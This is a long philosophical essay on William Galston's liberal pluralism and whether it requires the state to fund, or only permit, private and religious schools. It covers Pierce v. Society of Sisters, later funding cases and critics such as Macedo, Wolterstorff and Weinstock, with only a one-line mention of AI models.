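# The Liberal Pluralist Case for Publicly Funding Diverse Schools, and Whether It Extends to AI Models

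## What is the dispute over publicly funded schools about?

Most modern states require children to go to school and pay for at least some schools, but they differ over which ones to fund. In the United States, public money has gone mainly to common schools, which the government runs and which are meant to give children of every background one shared education. The Dutch government pays for dozens of kinds of school, including religious ones, without insisting on running them. The dispute is over which policy suits a state whose citizens disagree deeply about how to live. Legislators and courts mostly treat it as a question about money, while philosophers approach it by asking how much room a free society should make for ways of life that most of its members reject. The American political theorist William Galston thinks it should make a great deal of room, in schooling as elsewhere.

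### Paying, regulating and running

The economist Friedman (1955), in *The Role of Government in Education*, separated three roles that debates about "public education" often treat as one: requiring every child to get a minimum of schooling, paying for that schooling, and running the schools. Friedman accepted the first two because educating a child also benefits other people, who cannot practically be charged for the benefit. But this reasoning does not support governments running schools. Friedman thought governments had drifted into that role because they had always paid for education by covering the costs of their own institutions, which made paying for schools and running them look like one decision.

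Government can pay for schools, regulate them by requiring attendance and setting standards, and run them. It does all three for an ordinary American neighborhood school. Taxes pay for the school, officials set its standards, and a public school district employs its teachers.

The Dutch state supports 36 types of school on equal terms, including Catholic and Montessori schools, according to the education scholar Ashley Berner in Education Next's *To Improve Education in America, Look Beyond the Traditional School Model*. Countries with systems like this hold the schools they fund to academic requirements, such as a common curriculum and public examinations, and let each school teach the material within its own philosophy. Berner calls this arrangement, in which the state funds and regulates schools but does not run them, educational pluralism.

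Hill Military Academy, a for-profit boys' school in Oregon in the 1920s, is an example of a school with no public funding. About a hundred boys attended, and their families paid the whole bill, roughly $800 a year for each boy. The academy's courses still followed the requirements of the State Board of Education.

A state could also fund private schools without meaningful oversight, which Friedman did not propose. In *Pierce's Problems*, the law professor James Dwyer (2026) complains that American states now do this, sending billions of dollars to religious and other private schools. Dwyer is a critic, and his description is sweeping.

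Friedman proposed vouchers, which would give families public money to spend at a school of their choice. Each child would get up to a fixed sum per year for any approved school, whether a business, a charity or a church ran it. Officials would check that schools met minimum standards, including some common content, much as they inspect restaurants for hygiene. The proposal appealed partly because it seemed fairer to parents who choose private schools, who pay once in taxes for schools they don't use and again in fees. John Stuart Mill had suggested a similar separation of school finance from administration a century earlier, according to Education Next's *Choice & Freedom*.

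Milwaukee began the first American voucher program in 1989, for children from low-income families. *Multiple Choice* (Joint Economic Committee Republicans, 2019), a congressional report that favors more pluralism, put the number of pupils in private school choice programs at about half a million, out of 56.5 million schoolchildren nationwide. That number may soon be much larger. *Federal Education Tax Credit Rules Are Finally Here* (Lieberman, 2026) explains that from January 2027 a federal tax credit will repay donors, dollar for dollar, for gifts of up to $1,700 to scholarship organizations, whose scholarships can cover private tuition. The Treasury bears the cost, although the money never passes through it. *What Is the New Federal School Choice Tax Credit?* (Greene, 2026) reports that several Democratic governors are keeping their states out of the program.

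Much of the reason Americans came to treat public funding and government operation of schools as inseparable is religious. Nineteenth-century reformers wanted schools free of "sectarian" teaching, but in practice this meant schools that taught a broad Protestantism Catholics could not accept. In 1875 President Grant urged the country to give sectarian schools not one dollar, and a constitutional amendment to that effect passed the House and fell four votes short in the Senate. States then wrote the rule into their own constitutions, 33 of them by 1913. This account comes from the Joint Economic Committee Republicans and leans heavily on Berner's work, so the two should not count as independent evidence of the reformers' motives, though the votes and the state provisions are matters of record.

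### Three claims on one child

Parents, the state and the child each have a stake in what happens at school, and much of the disagreement comes from people weighing these interests differently.

Parents want to raise their children in their own convictions and choose teachers who will help. In 1925, lawyers for the Society of Sisters, a Catholic organization that ran schools in Oregon, argued bluntly to the Supreme Court that "the child of man is his parent's child and not the State's."

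The state wants adults who can read, support themselves and live together under common laws. Even Friedman, who would have sold off many public schools, thought a stable democracy was impossible without some widely shared values and a minimum of literacy. He also conceded "considerable force" to the worry that schools run by rival religious groups would divide citizens. But he doubted that vouchers would have this effect, since new secular schools might draw pupils away from religious ones. He offered no data for this prediction.

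A child has a claim to useful knowledge now and to the ability to judge for itself later. This claim is awkward because a seven-year-old cannot press it, and both parents and officials say they are doing so on the child's behalf. Friedman responded by treating the family as the unit whose freedom counts, and he admitted that this rested in considerable measure on expediency rather than principle.

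Dwyer rejects this convenient solution. He distinguishes two capacities in which a state can act. Under the "police power" it acts for everybody, balancing people's interests against one another, as when it builds roads or bans pollution. As *parens patriae*, a legal phrase for the guardian of people who cannot look after themselves, it owes loyalty only to the person in its care. Adults decide about their own education, so the state may not use the police power to direct it, and Dwyer sees no reason why that power should extend to children's education. He concludes that the state may make choices about a child's schooling only as the child's guardian. It follows that officials may not school children for the sake of a stronger economy, and that parents have no constitutional right of their own over their child's schooling.

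This is a minority position, and it relies heavily on the idea of a guardian. A state that acts for the child alone still has to decide what is good for the child, which is exactly what devout and secular parents disagree about. *Parents, Government, and Children* (Galston, 2002) makes a more modest claim. Policy has to consider children's normal development, their ability to contribute to the economy and society, and their growing capacity for independent judgment, but it also has to balance these with other considerations.

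### What Pierce settled

The American case usually cited in this debate is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). In November 1922 Oregon's voters approved a law, due to take effect in 1926, that required nearly every child between eight and sixteen to attend a public school. A parent who refused committed a misdemeanor, with each day of absence a separate offense, and risked a fine of up to $100, thirty days in jail, or both. The law excused children who had finished eighth grade or lived too far away, and it allowed teaching at home if the county superintendent gave written permission and examined the child every three months. It made no exception for private schools. In a summary published by the National Constitution Center, two law professors place the law in a period of widespread hostility to Catholics and identify parochial schools as its target.

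The Society of Sisters and Hill Military Academy sued and won. Justice McReynolds wrote that the law unreasonably interfered with the liberty of parents and guardians to direct their children's upbringing, and that no American government has a general power to "standardize its children" by making them learn only from public teachers.

The ruling left the states much of their power over schools. McReynolds listed powers that no one in the case had disputed: a state may inspect schools and examine their pupils, require every child to attend some school, insist on teachers of good character and "patriotic disposition," make schools teach subjects essential to citizenship, and forbid teaching that is plainly harmful to the public. The Society's own lawyers had relied on these powers, arguing that Oregon had no need to abolish private schools because it could already regulate them as much as it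 reasonably needed to. *Pierce* therefore protects private schools from abolition but does little to protect them from supervision.

Dwyer thinks *Pierce* contains almost no reasoning. No parent was a party to the case. The plaintiffs were school operators who mostly complained of lost business, and the Court took the parental right from a passing remark in *Meyer v. Nebraska*, a 1923 decision about teaching foreign languages, and cited it as settled doctrine. A reader can accept this criticism and still think Oregon's law was a bad one. But it does mean that *Pierce*, though good evidence of a parental right in American law, is only weak evidence that parents have a moral one.

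*Pierce* did not address public funding, as the Court made explicit in *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973). That case concerned a Mississippi program that lent free textbooks to pupils in public and private schools. About 34,000 of those pupils attended 107 all-white private schools that had opened as the public schools desegregated. Defenders of the program said that refusing the books would penalize parents for using their rights under *Pierce*. Chief Justice Burger answered that *Pierce* had affirmed the right of private schools to exist but had "said nothing of any supposed right" to a share of public funds. The Court also held that Mississippi could not give this kind of help to schools that discriminated by race, even though the Constitution does not itself forbid private bias. A state may therefore have to allow some schools that it is not permitted to fund.

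Nearly half a century later, the Court added a qualification in *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue*, a case about a $150 state tax credit for gifts to private school scholarship funds. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state "need not subsidize private education" (quoted in Education Week, 2020), but that a state that chooses to do so cannot exclude some private schools solely because they are religious.

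### Two kinds of liberal

In this debate, "liberal" refers to the view that state power is limited in scope, so that even an elected majority may not direct some parts of life, such as a person's religion. Friedman, Galston and Dwyer are all liberals in this sense. The word does not refer here to a party or to the American left.

Liberals disagree about what the limits are for. Some prize autonomy, the capacity to examine one's own way of life and change it. Others prize toleration, and want people to be able to live by their convictions whether or not they have ever questioned them. These aims rarely conflict for adults, but they often do in schooling. For example, a school might teach one faith as the truth, teach reading and arithmetic well, and mention other faiths only to refute them. Liberals who prize autonomy will ask whether its graduates could leave the faith if they came to doubt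 it, and may want the state to step in if they could not. Liberals who prize toleration will leave the school alone unless it harms its pupils or makes them unfit to live peaceably with outsiders. Galston sides with toleration, but he also gives weight to independent judgment, so the two camps overlap.

Both kinds of liberal must answer whether the state has to permit schools with different values and whether it has to pay for them. The same two questions arise for AI models with different values, since a government could allow such models without buying or subsidizing any.

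Americans largely agree that nonpublic schools should be allowed. Galston describes near-universal support for an arrangement much like the one *Pierce* left in place, in which government may require schooling, regulate it, tax for it and run its own schools, but may not create a monopoly. The remaining dispute is over how tightly the state may regulate schooling.

The dispute is about public funding, and much of it now concerns the conditions attached. Colorado requires preschools that take its money to sign a pledge not to discriminate over sexual orientation or gender identity. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) report in *Supreme Court hears religious freedom case centered on universal pre-K program* that the Archdiocese of Denver wants its preschools to receive the money and still be able to turn away LGBTQ families. After the Supreme Court heard the case in November 2026, Walsh (2026) judged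 in *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?* that the justices seemed ready to side with the preschools.

The dispute also concerns charter schools, which outside organizations run with public funding. Two months earlier, a federal court had ruled for a Jewish organization that wants to open the first religious charter school (Modan, 2026, *Federal court clears way for first religious public charter school*). The Supreme Court had already deadlocked on the issue. The law scholar Charles Russo, in the Free Speech Center's *Are religious charter schools constitutional?* (2026), suggests that the new case, from Oklahoma, may be the next step in the Court's growing acceptance of public aid to religious schools.

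## What is Galston's Diversity State, and how does he argue for it?

Galston traces the disagreement between liberals who prize autonomy and those who prize toleration to two periods of European history. The Reformation split Western Christianity in the sixteenth century, and after long religious wars Catholics and Protestants had to agree on how to live in the same country. Liberals who take that settlement as their model want the state to protect differences. Others, including Mill, look to the Enlightenment and its ideal of judging for oneself instead of deferring to inherited authority. They want the state to help its citizens become autonomous.

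Galston (2002) sides with the settlement after the Reformation in *Two Concepts of Liberalism*, a chapter of his book *Liberal Pluralism* that shares its title with his 1995 article. He writes that liberalism is about "the protection of legitimate diversity." He thinks a state that makes autonomy its goal reduces diversity because it pressures people whose way of life rests on tradition or obedience. A monk who has promised to obey his abbot may have a good life without ever having compared it with the alternatives.

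The book's best-known formula calls for "maximum feasible space for the enactment of individual and group differences," limited only by the unity a liberal society needs. The Princeton political theorist Stephen Macedo quotes it in *Liberal Pluralism*, his review in The American Prospect. A state that follows this formula is a Diversity State. It practices maximum feasible accommodation, which means that officials make room for a way of life wherever they can while still performing the state's essential tasks.

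In a 2002 discussion of the book, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom*, Galston said he wanted a defense of liberal democracy that believers and unbelievers could both accept. France had lacked one for nearly two centuries, while militant secularists fought an aggrieved Catholic Church. He had seen a milder version of this conflict as issues director for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, when Christians angry at what they saw as the Democrats' secularism organized against the party.

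### Three concepts

Galston takes value pluralism, a claim about what is good, from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that people must often choose between equally ultimate ends and sacrifice one for another. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* (2004), Galston defines value pluralists as rejecting both theories that measure every good on a single scale, as a utilitarian does who counts only satisfied desires, and theories that rank all goods in a complete order of importance. Value pluralists therefore deny that any one good is highest for everybody or that any one value outranks the rest in all circumstances. Galston applies this even to justice, which the philosopher John Rawls called the first virtue of social institutions.

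Value pluralists, unlike relativists, think the distinction between good and bad is objective and that some ways of life are bad. But they also think there are many decent ways of life, which nobody can rank from best to worst for all people.

Galston's main evidence is ordinary experience. Most people have had to give up one good thing for another, and he thinks their regret makes most sense if the good they lost differed in kind from the good they chose. On Galston's account, a utilitarian who has picked the option with the most good has nothing to regret. He describes a mother who must sacrifice one of her children to save the other. She has done her best, but if she felt no regret at all, that would suggest moral indifference.

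In *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston* (Galston, Bolagnos and colleagues, 2006), a written exchange from the previous year, Roberto Merrill questioned the argument from regret. He imagined a person who values only happiness and who gives one stranger twenty minutes of it instead of giving another stranger ten. Merrill thought that person could still reasonably regret that the second stranger got nothing. Speranta Dumitru replied that the example may rely on a second value, concern for each individual, in which case it would support Galston. Regret seems to be suggestive evidence for value pluralism at most. Galston does not claim much more, since he told the 2002 audience that he had no proof of value pluralism and that nobody ever would.

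Political pluralism is the view that families, churches and voluntary associations have authority of their own, and that the state's authority, though distinctive, does not come first in every sphere. Galston came to this view through doubts about Aristotle's claim that the political community rightly directs all other human associations. Public law shapes families and churches, but in Galston's view it no more creates them than environmental law creates air and water, so they need not follow the state's principles. The Catholic Church may refuse to ordain women, although a business that turned women away would break the law. Galston also thinks the Supreme Court was right to let the Boy Scouts exclude a gay member, though he hoped boycotts would change the Scouts' minds.

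People have expressive liberty when others do not stop them from living by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning, or make it much harder to do so. Galston presumes that groups as well as individuals should have it, and he describes it as religious freedom extended to secular convictions. Unlike autonomy, it depends only on whether people can act on their beliefs, so a traditionalist who has never questioned her upbringing can have it in full. The beliefs must be serious. Galston would excuse Jehovah's Witnesses from saluting the flag, which they regard as idolatry, but not a pupil who merely dislikes the bloodthirsty words of a national anthem.

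### From plural goods to a burden of proof

Galston gives his argument in pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

1. There are many genuine goods, and reason supplies no single ranking of them that holds for everyone.
2. Above a floor of basic decency, people can therefore reasonably build their lives around different goods.
3. A state that imposes one ranking cannot give the people it coerces a reason that binds them all.
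4. Any policy that depends on such a ranking is therefore presumptively illegitimate.
5. Living by one's own convictions is a very important good, so the state bears the burden of proof whenever it restricts this freedom, whatever its reason.

Most of this argument limits the reasons a state may give for its actions. Galston borrows the term "estoppel" from law, where it refers to a rule that stops someone from relying on a particular argument. If a legislature closed a monastery school because it considered contemplation an inferior way to live, it would be relying on a ranking that nobody can establish. Value pluralism would give no reason to object if the legislature closed the school because its roof was about to collapse, since that decision wouldn't rank ways of life.

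The burden of proof in the final step is much broader, since it would require the legislature to show that the roof really was dangerous and that repairs would not be enough. Much of the criticism of Galston concerns how he gets from the narrow conclusion about reasons to this broad one about burdens.

Galston explains the burden by drawing on W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that some considerations always count for or against an act, though no formula determines how much. A promise, for example, is a reason to do what one promised, and a person needs more than a competing preference to justify breaking it. Galston thinks expressive liberty has this kind of standing in politics, so governments may override it, but only for weighty reasons.

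### What the state may still do

Galston thinks governments can often meet the burden. He wants a state of limited scope that is strong within its limits, and he accepts several grounds for restricting a way of life:

- The state may keep public order and set rules for groups whose activities get in one another's way.
- It may prevent the great evils of human life. He lists tyranny, genocide, cruelty and humiliation, mass starvation and deadly epidemics, and he would let no religion practice human sacrifice.
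- It may defend itself against threats from inside or outside, even at some cost to valuable liberties.
- It may provide civic education, so long as it keeps to the virtues and skills that citizens of a diverse society need. Tolerance comes first among these. By tolerance Galston means refusing to impose one's views by state power, which leaves a tolerant citizen free to criticize her neighbors' beliefs.
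- It must protect people's right to leave the groups they belong to.

Galston's argument relies heavily on the right to leave, or right of exit, because he lets groups govern themselves by illiberal rules. He proposes two tests for this right. Leaving must be possible in practice, so a commune that keeps all the property of departing members fails. A group's education and culture also must not destroy its members' capacity to choose, and he compares destroying it to brainwashing. *Liberal Pluralism* contains a more detailed standard. According to Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Galston requires that people know about other ways of life, can assess them, are psychologically able to take them up, and have the skills to take part in at least some of them.

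Galston keeps civic education narrow because he thinks demanding ideals of citizenship call for intrusive government. In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism* (1999), he retells Rousseau's story of a Spartan mother who hears that her five sons have died in battle, brushes the news aside and asks who won. A state that wanted citizens like her would have to weaken their ties to their families. A liberal democracy needs much less from its citizens, and he sees little evidence that illiberal associations undermine it. Nineteenth-century Protestants feared that Catholic immigrants would never make good democrats, but they were wrong. He also cites research that found that churches are important places to learn political skills, especially for people with little money or education.

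Galston's principle of maximum feasible accommodation sometimes requires public schools to make room for religious objections and practices. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, fundamentalist parents in Tennessee objected on religious grounds to their children's schoolbooks. Galston argues that the schools should have accepted the parents' original request because they could have done so without harming civic order. For similar reasons, he regards France's ban on headscarves in schools as an abuse of public power.

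Other cases show how rough the limits are. In *Liberal Pluralism*, his review of the book, Green observes that human sacrifice is too easy an example, since no liberal theory would tolerate it. He presses Galston on infant circumcision, which Galston considers unproblematic. Green sees a moral difference between removing part of one's own genitals and part of somebody else's. Asked in the 2005 exchange about the cutting of girls' genitals, Galston called it a hard case and said he was not sure what to think. That is surprising, since he counts cruelty among the evils that every state should prevent. It suggests that his floor of basic decency settles fewer real disputes than his list of great evils implies.

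### Weighing goods and favoring one of them

Macedo accepts value pluralism but doubts that it has any consequences for American policy. At the 2002 discussion he observed that practically everyone who argues about schools already grants the claims of parents, state and child, and that a person can be a convinced pluralist without knowing how to weigh them. Galston admits this, but he then puts what Macedo, in his review, calls "a heavy thumb" on the scales in favor of diversity. Macedo thinks a consistent pluralist would weigh parental, religious and public purposes case by case.

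Macedo also fears the effect on democracy. Galston's model is the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a federal law that told courts to be skeptical of rules that burdened religious practice, even rules that applied to everyone. The Supreme Court struck it down in part. Galston would extend the same protection to secular convictions. Macedo replies that nearly every general law burdens somebody, from a zoning rule that stops a church from expanding to a science curriculum that includes evolution. He compares the result to the *Lochner* era of the early twentieth century, when judges used a presumption in favor of economic liberty to block regulation.

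Some of this alarm seems excessive. Melissa Rogers of the Pew Forum, which co-organized the event, pointed out that the Act exempted successful objectors from a law but left it in force for everyone else. A presumption with exceptions also need not paralyze a legislature, and Macedo himself complains that Galston leaves its strength vague. A weak presumption would do little damage, though it would also do little to help the groups Galston wants to protect.

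Macedo's logical point is harder to answer. Even if goods are many and have no fixed ranking, it doesn't follow that diversity outweighs equality or a shared education. Galston replies in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* that pluralists can recognize strong presumptions, as Ross did, without claiming that any value always takes priority. This shows that a presumption for expressive liberty is compatible with pluralism, but not that it follows from pluralism.

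The argument about estoppel survives Macedo's criticism, but lawmakers can usually avoid it because they seldom declare that a religious minority lives badly. Someone defending Oregon's 1922 ban on private schools could have appealed to civic unity alone, without ranking any way of life above another. To resist that defense, Galston needs political pluralism and expressive liberty. He told his questioners in 2005 that value pluralism and political pluralism are independent parts of his theory's foundation. His general burden of proof therefore depends mainly on the claims that associations have authority of their own and that living by one's convictions matters a great deal. A critic of the presumption could partly accept both claims and still give them less weight than he does.

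### Believers in a highest good

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Yale philosopher of religion, likes Galston's politics and places the burden of proof where Galston does, but he objects to the underlying philosophy. He agrees with Galston that no complete ranking of all values holds for all people in all circumstances, and finds the opposite view preposterous. But Galston also denies that there is a highest good for everyone. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims believe there is one, which consists in standing in the right relation to God. They will reject Galston's premise, and they may well be the majority in the United States.

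Galston answered with survey research by the sociologist Alan Wolfe, in which 70 to 80 percent of Americans said their religion is one of many true paths to God rather than the only one. Wolterstorff was not convinced, and he seems right. People who believe in many paths to God can still hold the belief at issue, that reaching God is the highest good for everybody, including people who care more about their nation.

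Galston's other replies are stronger. He argues in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* that a philosopher may assert something as the true basis of a just society without requiring citizens to agree. New American citizens, for example, swear loyalty to the Constitution but need not affirm the truths proclaimed in the Declaration of Independence. He says that coercion is what shows disrespect to dissenters, and his theory restrains it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he treats believers unfairly, but it still leaves him without an argument that would persuade them, and persuading them was one of his reasons for writing the book.

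Believers may have their own arguments for this kind of politics. A philosopher in the audience remarked that a person can believe her religion is true and, because of what it teaches about God and human nature, oppose any use of state power to impose it. Wolterstorff suspected that no single argument for this politics would appeal to everyone. If so, Galston's conclusions could have wide support even though his premises do not.

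### Unity, wetlands and autonomy

At the end of the discussion, Wolterstorff raised a further difficulty that is important for schools. Galston lets the state restrict expressive liberty to protect civic unity and individual security, but Americans also accept restrictions for other purposes. For example, the law stops owners from draining their wetlands, although doing so normally threatens neither unity nor anyone's safety. Wolterstorff asked why the state may limit liberty for those purposes but not to make everyone autonomous. He found nothing in value pluralism that makes autonomy a worse reason than unity.

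The wetlands example may be a weaker objection to Galston than it seems, because a landowner who wants to drain a marsh is rarely acting on his deepest convictions. On autonomy, Galston can distinguish the conditions that make any decent life possible from an ideal of the best life. "Decency is one thing, perfection another," he wrote in an exchange published with colleagues. Civic order lets monks, farmers and skeptics all pursue their own ends, while a policy of producing autonomous people favors the skeptics.

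Whether this answer works depends on how much autonomy a person needs to have a choice at all. Daniel Weinstock, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, thinks she needs quite a lot. He starts by arguing that it is odd for Galston, a value pluralist, to ask the state to accommodate the Amish and other close-knit religious groups. Value pluralists believe that people who recognize only one true way to live are mistaken, and members of these groups seem to make this mistake, so one would expect pluralists to want them to learn better.

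Galston concedes that there is "no direct road from value pluralism to tolerance." He adds that truth is only one value among many, and that some good ways of life may depend on illusions. Weinstock thinks this confuses the theorist's point of view with the believer's. A theorist looking from outside can accept a useful illusion, but the believer cares about truth as much as anyone and would probably be offended by the suggestion that she didn't.

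He then argues that people need some degree of autonomy to value anything. A woman raised in a strict faith might say that she has no choice about her values. If her upbringing had completely fixed them, she could not tell whether they were real or sham, and people could never be converted, though they sometimes are. More plausibly, her upbringing strongly inclines her toward her faith and she would give it up only under heavy pressure, or she has decided to treat it as beyond question. In either case she is exercising autonomy. Weinstock thinks this vindicates the liberals who make autonomy a requirement of any good life.

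The argument proves less than that, because Weinstock uses such a minimal definition of autonomy that lifelong loyalty to a tradition counts as autonomous. Galston objects to a state that promotes the outlook of Socrates or Mill, who wanted people to examine their beliefs critically. He could accept that a devout woman is autonomous in Weinstock's sense and conclude that the state need not change her.

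Weinstock's stronger objection concerns the right of exit. He imagines a community that trains girls only for housework and motherhood and teaches that any other life is shameful. Under Galston's four conditions, these girls lack a meaningful right to leave. To give them one, the state would have to require a curriculum that contradicted the community's teaching about women and weakened its psychological hold on the girls, which looks much like an education for autonomy. Galston must either relax the conditions and abandon the girls, or enforce them and end up close to the liberals he opposes.

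Galston replies that exit requires far less than autonomy. The state must prevent imprisonment and brainwashing, but it can do so without teaching children to criticize their own traditions. Exit and autonomy are different standards, but the four conditions in his book are considerably more demanding than the two tests in his reply, so a critic can fairly ask which he means. Weinstock suggests that the two kinds of liberal differ mostly in emphasis, since those who prize autonomy ought to value faithfulness too. How the right of exit should apply to children, who can't simply leave, is a separate and harder question.

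### Can a pluralist put liberty first?

A more general objection applies to any attempt to derive liberalism from value pluralism. Liberty is one good among many, and if nobody can rank goods, nobody can put liberty first. The British political philosopher John Gray concluded that an illiberal society is not necessarily worse than a liberal one. Arneson, in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, a direct reply to Galston, holds that pluralism creates no presumption in favor of liberty, so there is no point in asking how far the presumption extends. Suppose a government moves someone from a contemplative life to an active one, and neither life is better. The difficulty of comparing them does not by itself explain why the government did wrong.

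Galston answers Gray by distinguishing defensive from offensive uses of pluralism. People who freely choose a life of strict obedience can cite pluralism to defend it as one of many legitimate lives, but not to force others to join them or to stop members who have lost their faith from leaving. Keeping someone against her will would make her a mere means to other people's way of life.

Green calls this argument important, and it explains why illiberal groups must let members go. But it depends on the principle that nobody may treat another person as a mere means, a separate moral commitment that a pluralist could in theory reject. Boutland (2017) proposes a different repair, separating personal values, which guide individual lives, from political ones. A pluralist could then rank liberty highly in politics while refusing to rank the ways of life that people choose.

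In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, Galston says that a constitution selects some public values and ranks them above others. He concedes that, among constitutions that secure public order and basic decency, no single ranking is rationally preferable to all the rest. A country could therefore reasonably adopt a constitution that ranks equality, or a shared education, above the accommodation of groups. Galston would object if it did so to promote one ideal of human life, but it would be harder to fault on his principles if it did so for the sake of equal opportunity. His argument supports the Diversity State as one good form of government, but is less successful at showing that every free country ought to have one.

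Green doubts that pluralism is needed to justify the toleration Galston defends. Galston counts a practice as tolerated when the state does not forcibly prohibit it, and almost any plausible moral theory can support a rebuttable presumption against prohibition. Mill, for example, was a utilitarian who argued for tolerating Mormon polygamy. Green adds that religious and cultural groups now usually want more than freedom from prohibition. They want tax credits for parochial schools, for example, as well as permission for the schools to exist. Green classes such demands as partly offensive claims in Galston's sense, because they ask other people to support the group's way of life.

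## Does liberal pluralism require the state to pay, or only to permit?

Galston's principle of maximum feasible accommodation clearly supports parents who want the state to leave their school alone. For it to also support parents who want the state to pay the tuition, a refusal to pay must burden them, and Galston's statements of the principle don't settle whether it does.

### From toleration to subsidy

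Galston (2002), in *Three Sources of Liberal Pluralism*, illustrates expressive liberty by describing how the Inquisition forced Jews in Spain and Portugal to renounce their religious practices or endure persecution. In his 1999 article, Galston places the burden of proof on those who want to "shape or restrict" the internal life of private associations, and he starts from *Meyer*, *Pierce* and a decision that let Amish parents keep their teenagers out of high school. In all three cases people were resisting state interference, and nobody asked for public funding. Arneson, who rejects Galston's presumption, also understands it as a presumption against interference.

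A state that declines to pay for a Catholic school has not interfered with it in this sense, since the school stays open and its lessons stay the same. To get from Galston's principle to public money, someone has to argue roughly like this:

1. The state must justify any policy that makes it impossible, or much harder, for people to live by their deepest convictions.
2. For many parents, choosing a school is part of living by those convictions.
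3. *The extra premise:* when a state pays for public schools but refuses to fund the school a family wants, it burdens that family by making it much harder to live by its convictions.
4. So the state must justify its refusal.
5. If it cannot, it must fund the school.

Galston accepts step 1. His 2011 article on authority over education supports step 2, because he treats raising children as an important, though limited, part of parents' expressive liberty. Step 4 only shifts the burden of proof to the state, which could still meet it, for instance by showing that a school did not teach its pupils to read.

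Step 3 is the controversial one. Galston's definition gives it some support, because he counts constraints that make a way of life "significantly more difficult" as well as those that make it impossible, and a large bill can make a way of life more difficult. But he also requires that somebody impose the constraint, and it's unclear whether a state imposes one by withholding money.

### Two families

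Suppose the Harts and the Osmans each have one child and each pay $4,000 a year in school taxes. (All figures here are invented.) The Harts use the local public school, which charges no tuition and spends $12,000 a year on each pupil, mostly from other people's taxes. The Osmans want a religious education for their daughter and pay $8,000 a year in tuition at a private school. The Osmans therefore spend $12,000 a year on schooling, compared with the Harts' $4,000.

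Has the state burdened the Osmans, or has it merely declined to subsidize them? To call something a burden is to claim that it leaves someone worse off than some alternative would. The answer therefore changes with the alternative, or baseline:

| Baseline | What the Osmans would pay | What they pay now | Their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public schooling and no school taxes | $8,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
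| The present system | $12,000 | $12,000 | None |
| Public funding for whichever school a family chooses | $4,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The last row ignores the extra taxes that such a policy would probably need.

If there were no public schooling, the Osmans would pay tuition but no school tax, so the present system costs them $4,000 a year. On this comparison, they could ask for their $4,000 back but not for the whole $8,000 tuition, which is less than voucher advocates usually want. A neighbor without children pays the same $4,000, and few people would call that a burden on the neighbor's deepest convictions.

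If the present system is the baseline, the Osmans have lost nothing. The state offers their daughter the same free place it offers the Harts' child, and her parents have turned it down. A voucher would be a new benefit, and a legislature that refused it would leave the Osmans where they were.

People who think the state burdens the Osmans by the full $8,000 usually have the last baseline in mind. Berkowitz's *Liberalism and School Choice* quotes the legal scholar Michael McConnell, who wants families to be able to spend "their fair share of education funding" at schools they choose. If every child has a share that follows her to the school her family chooses, the state has kept the Osman girl's share. But the five steps are supposed to establish that she has such a share, so measuring the burden this way assumes the conclusion.

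Defenders of the present system have a similar problem, because it is only one of several arrangements that Americans have tried. In *The Right Thing* (Brookings, 2001), the education historian Diane Ravitch recalls that in the early nineteenth century New York State divided its education funds among New York City's church schools. California's first school law, in 1851, promised public money to any religious school that met state requirements. Someone who took that law as the baseline would conclude that the state had taken funding away from the Osmans. Mill, as Berkowitz also recounts, wanted the state to require education but to pay for it only when parents could not. By that standard, the Osmans are getting normal treatment, unless they are poor, and the Harts are getting a subsidy.

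This history doesn't show which arrangement is just, but it makes it hard for Galston to treat the present system as given, because his political pluralism denies that a family's authority comes from the state.

### Does compulsory schooling change the answer?

In *Education Is Speech*, the law professor Philip Hamburger tries to establish the burden without relying on a fair share. He grants that nothing would be wrong if parents merely had to pay for their own educational choices. But states also require parents to educate their children, and they offer free schooling only in their own schools. Hamburger argues that this combination forces parents either to submit to the government's teaching or to pay to escape it. He bases the claim on freedom of speech, since education consists almost entirely of speech, and builds on an earlier article by Stephen Gilles. His second argument does not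 depend on compulsion. A state may not offer a benefit on condition that people give up a constitutional right, and he thinks free public schooling does this, because parents get it only if they accept the state's educational speech in place of their own. He leaves the remedy to legislatures, which might choose tax relief or vouchers.

The point about compulsion is weaker than it looks. An attendance law costs a parent money if she would otherwise have kept her child out of school. The Osmans would have paid for a religious education anyway, so the law costs them nothing extra. They are worse off than the Harts because the Harts' school is free, and whether that wrongs them again depends on the baseline.

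Hamburger's argument about pressure is stronger. Free schooling draws families toward public schools, especially poor families. Some evidence suggests that price matters a good deal. Ravitch reports a survey by the political scientist Terry Moe in which 52 percent of public school parents, and 67 percent of those in inner cities, said they would send their children to private schools if money were no obstacle. The question was hypothetical, but the percentages are large.

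However, they are not good evidence for step 3, which concerns people's deepest convictions. Berkowitz, who favors school choice and also draws on Moe's work, writes that low-income parents who use choice programs mainly want a better basic education, and that religion is not their primary reason. Wanting a better education is an excellent reason to want another school, but it supports an argument about equal opportunity, not one about expressive liberty.

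The burden of tuition also depends on income. Tuition of $8,000 takes a fifth of a $40,000 income and a fiftieth of a $400,000 one. If a policy must make a way of life *significantly* more difficult to count as a constraint, only poorer families with strong convictions are clearly constrained. Even if step 3 is true of them, it supports helping those families, which is closer to Mill's proposal than to Friedman's voucher for every child.

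### Who carries the burden of proof?

Macedo raised a version of this argument in his opening remarks at the 2002 discussion of Galston's book. He said that a decision to subsidize public schools but not religious ones could be seen as a burden, and he was not sure why it wouldn't be. If Galston meant his principle seriously, Macedo said, there should be "a very strong presumption in favor of funding religious schools." Macedo offered this as a reason to reject the principle. He feared that a heavy presumption would cut short the debate over vouchers, and he wanted to leave decisions about subsidies to ordinary democratic politics.

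Later in the discussion, a panelist asked why the burden of proof should not fall on those who defend the public school system against the objections of religious minorities. The panelist reasoned that a regulated voucher system would presumably be consistent with civic order, and that the existing system seemed to tilt against those minorities' communities. Pew Research Center's transcript attributes the question to Wolterstorff, but it continues Macedo's argument, and Wolterstorff had earlier said that he places the burden of proof where Galston does.

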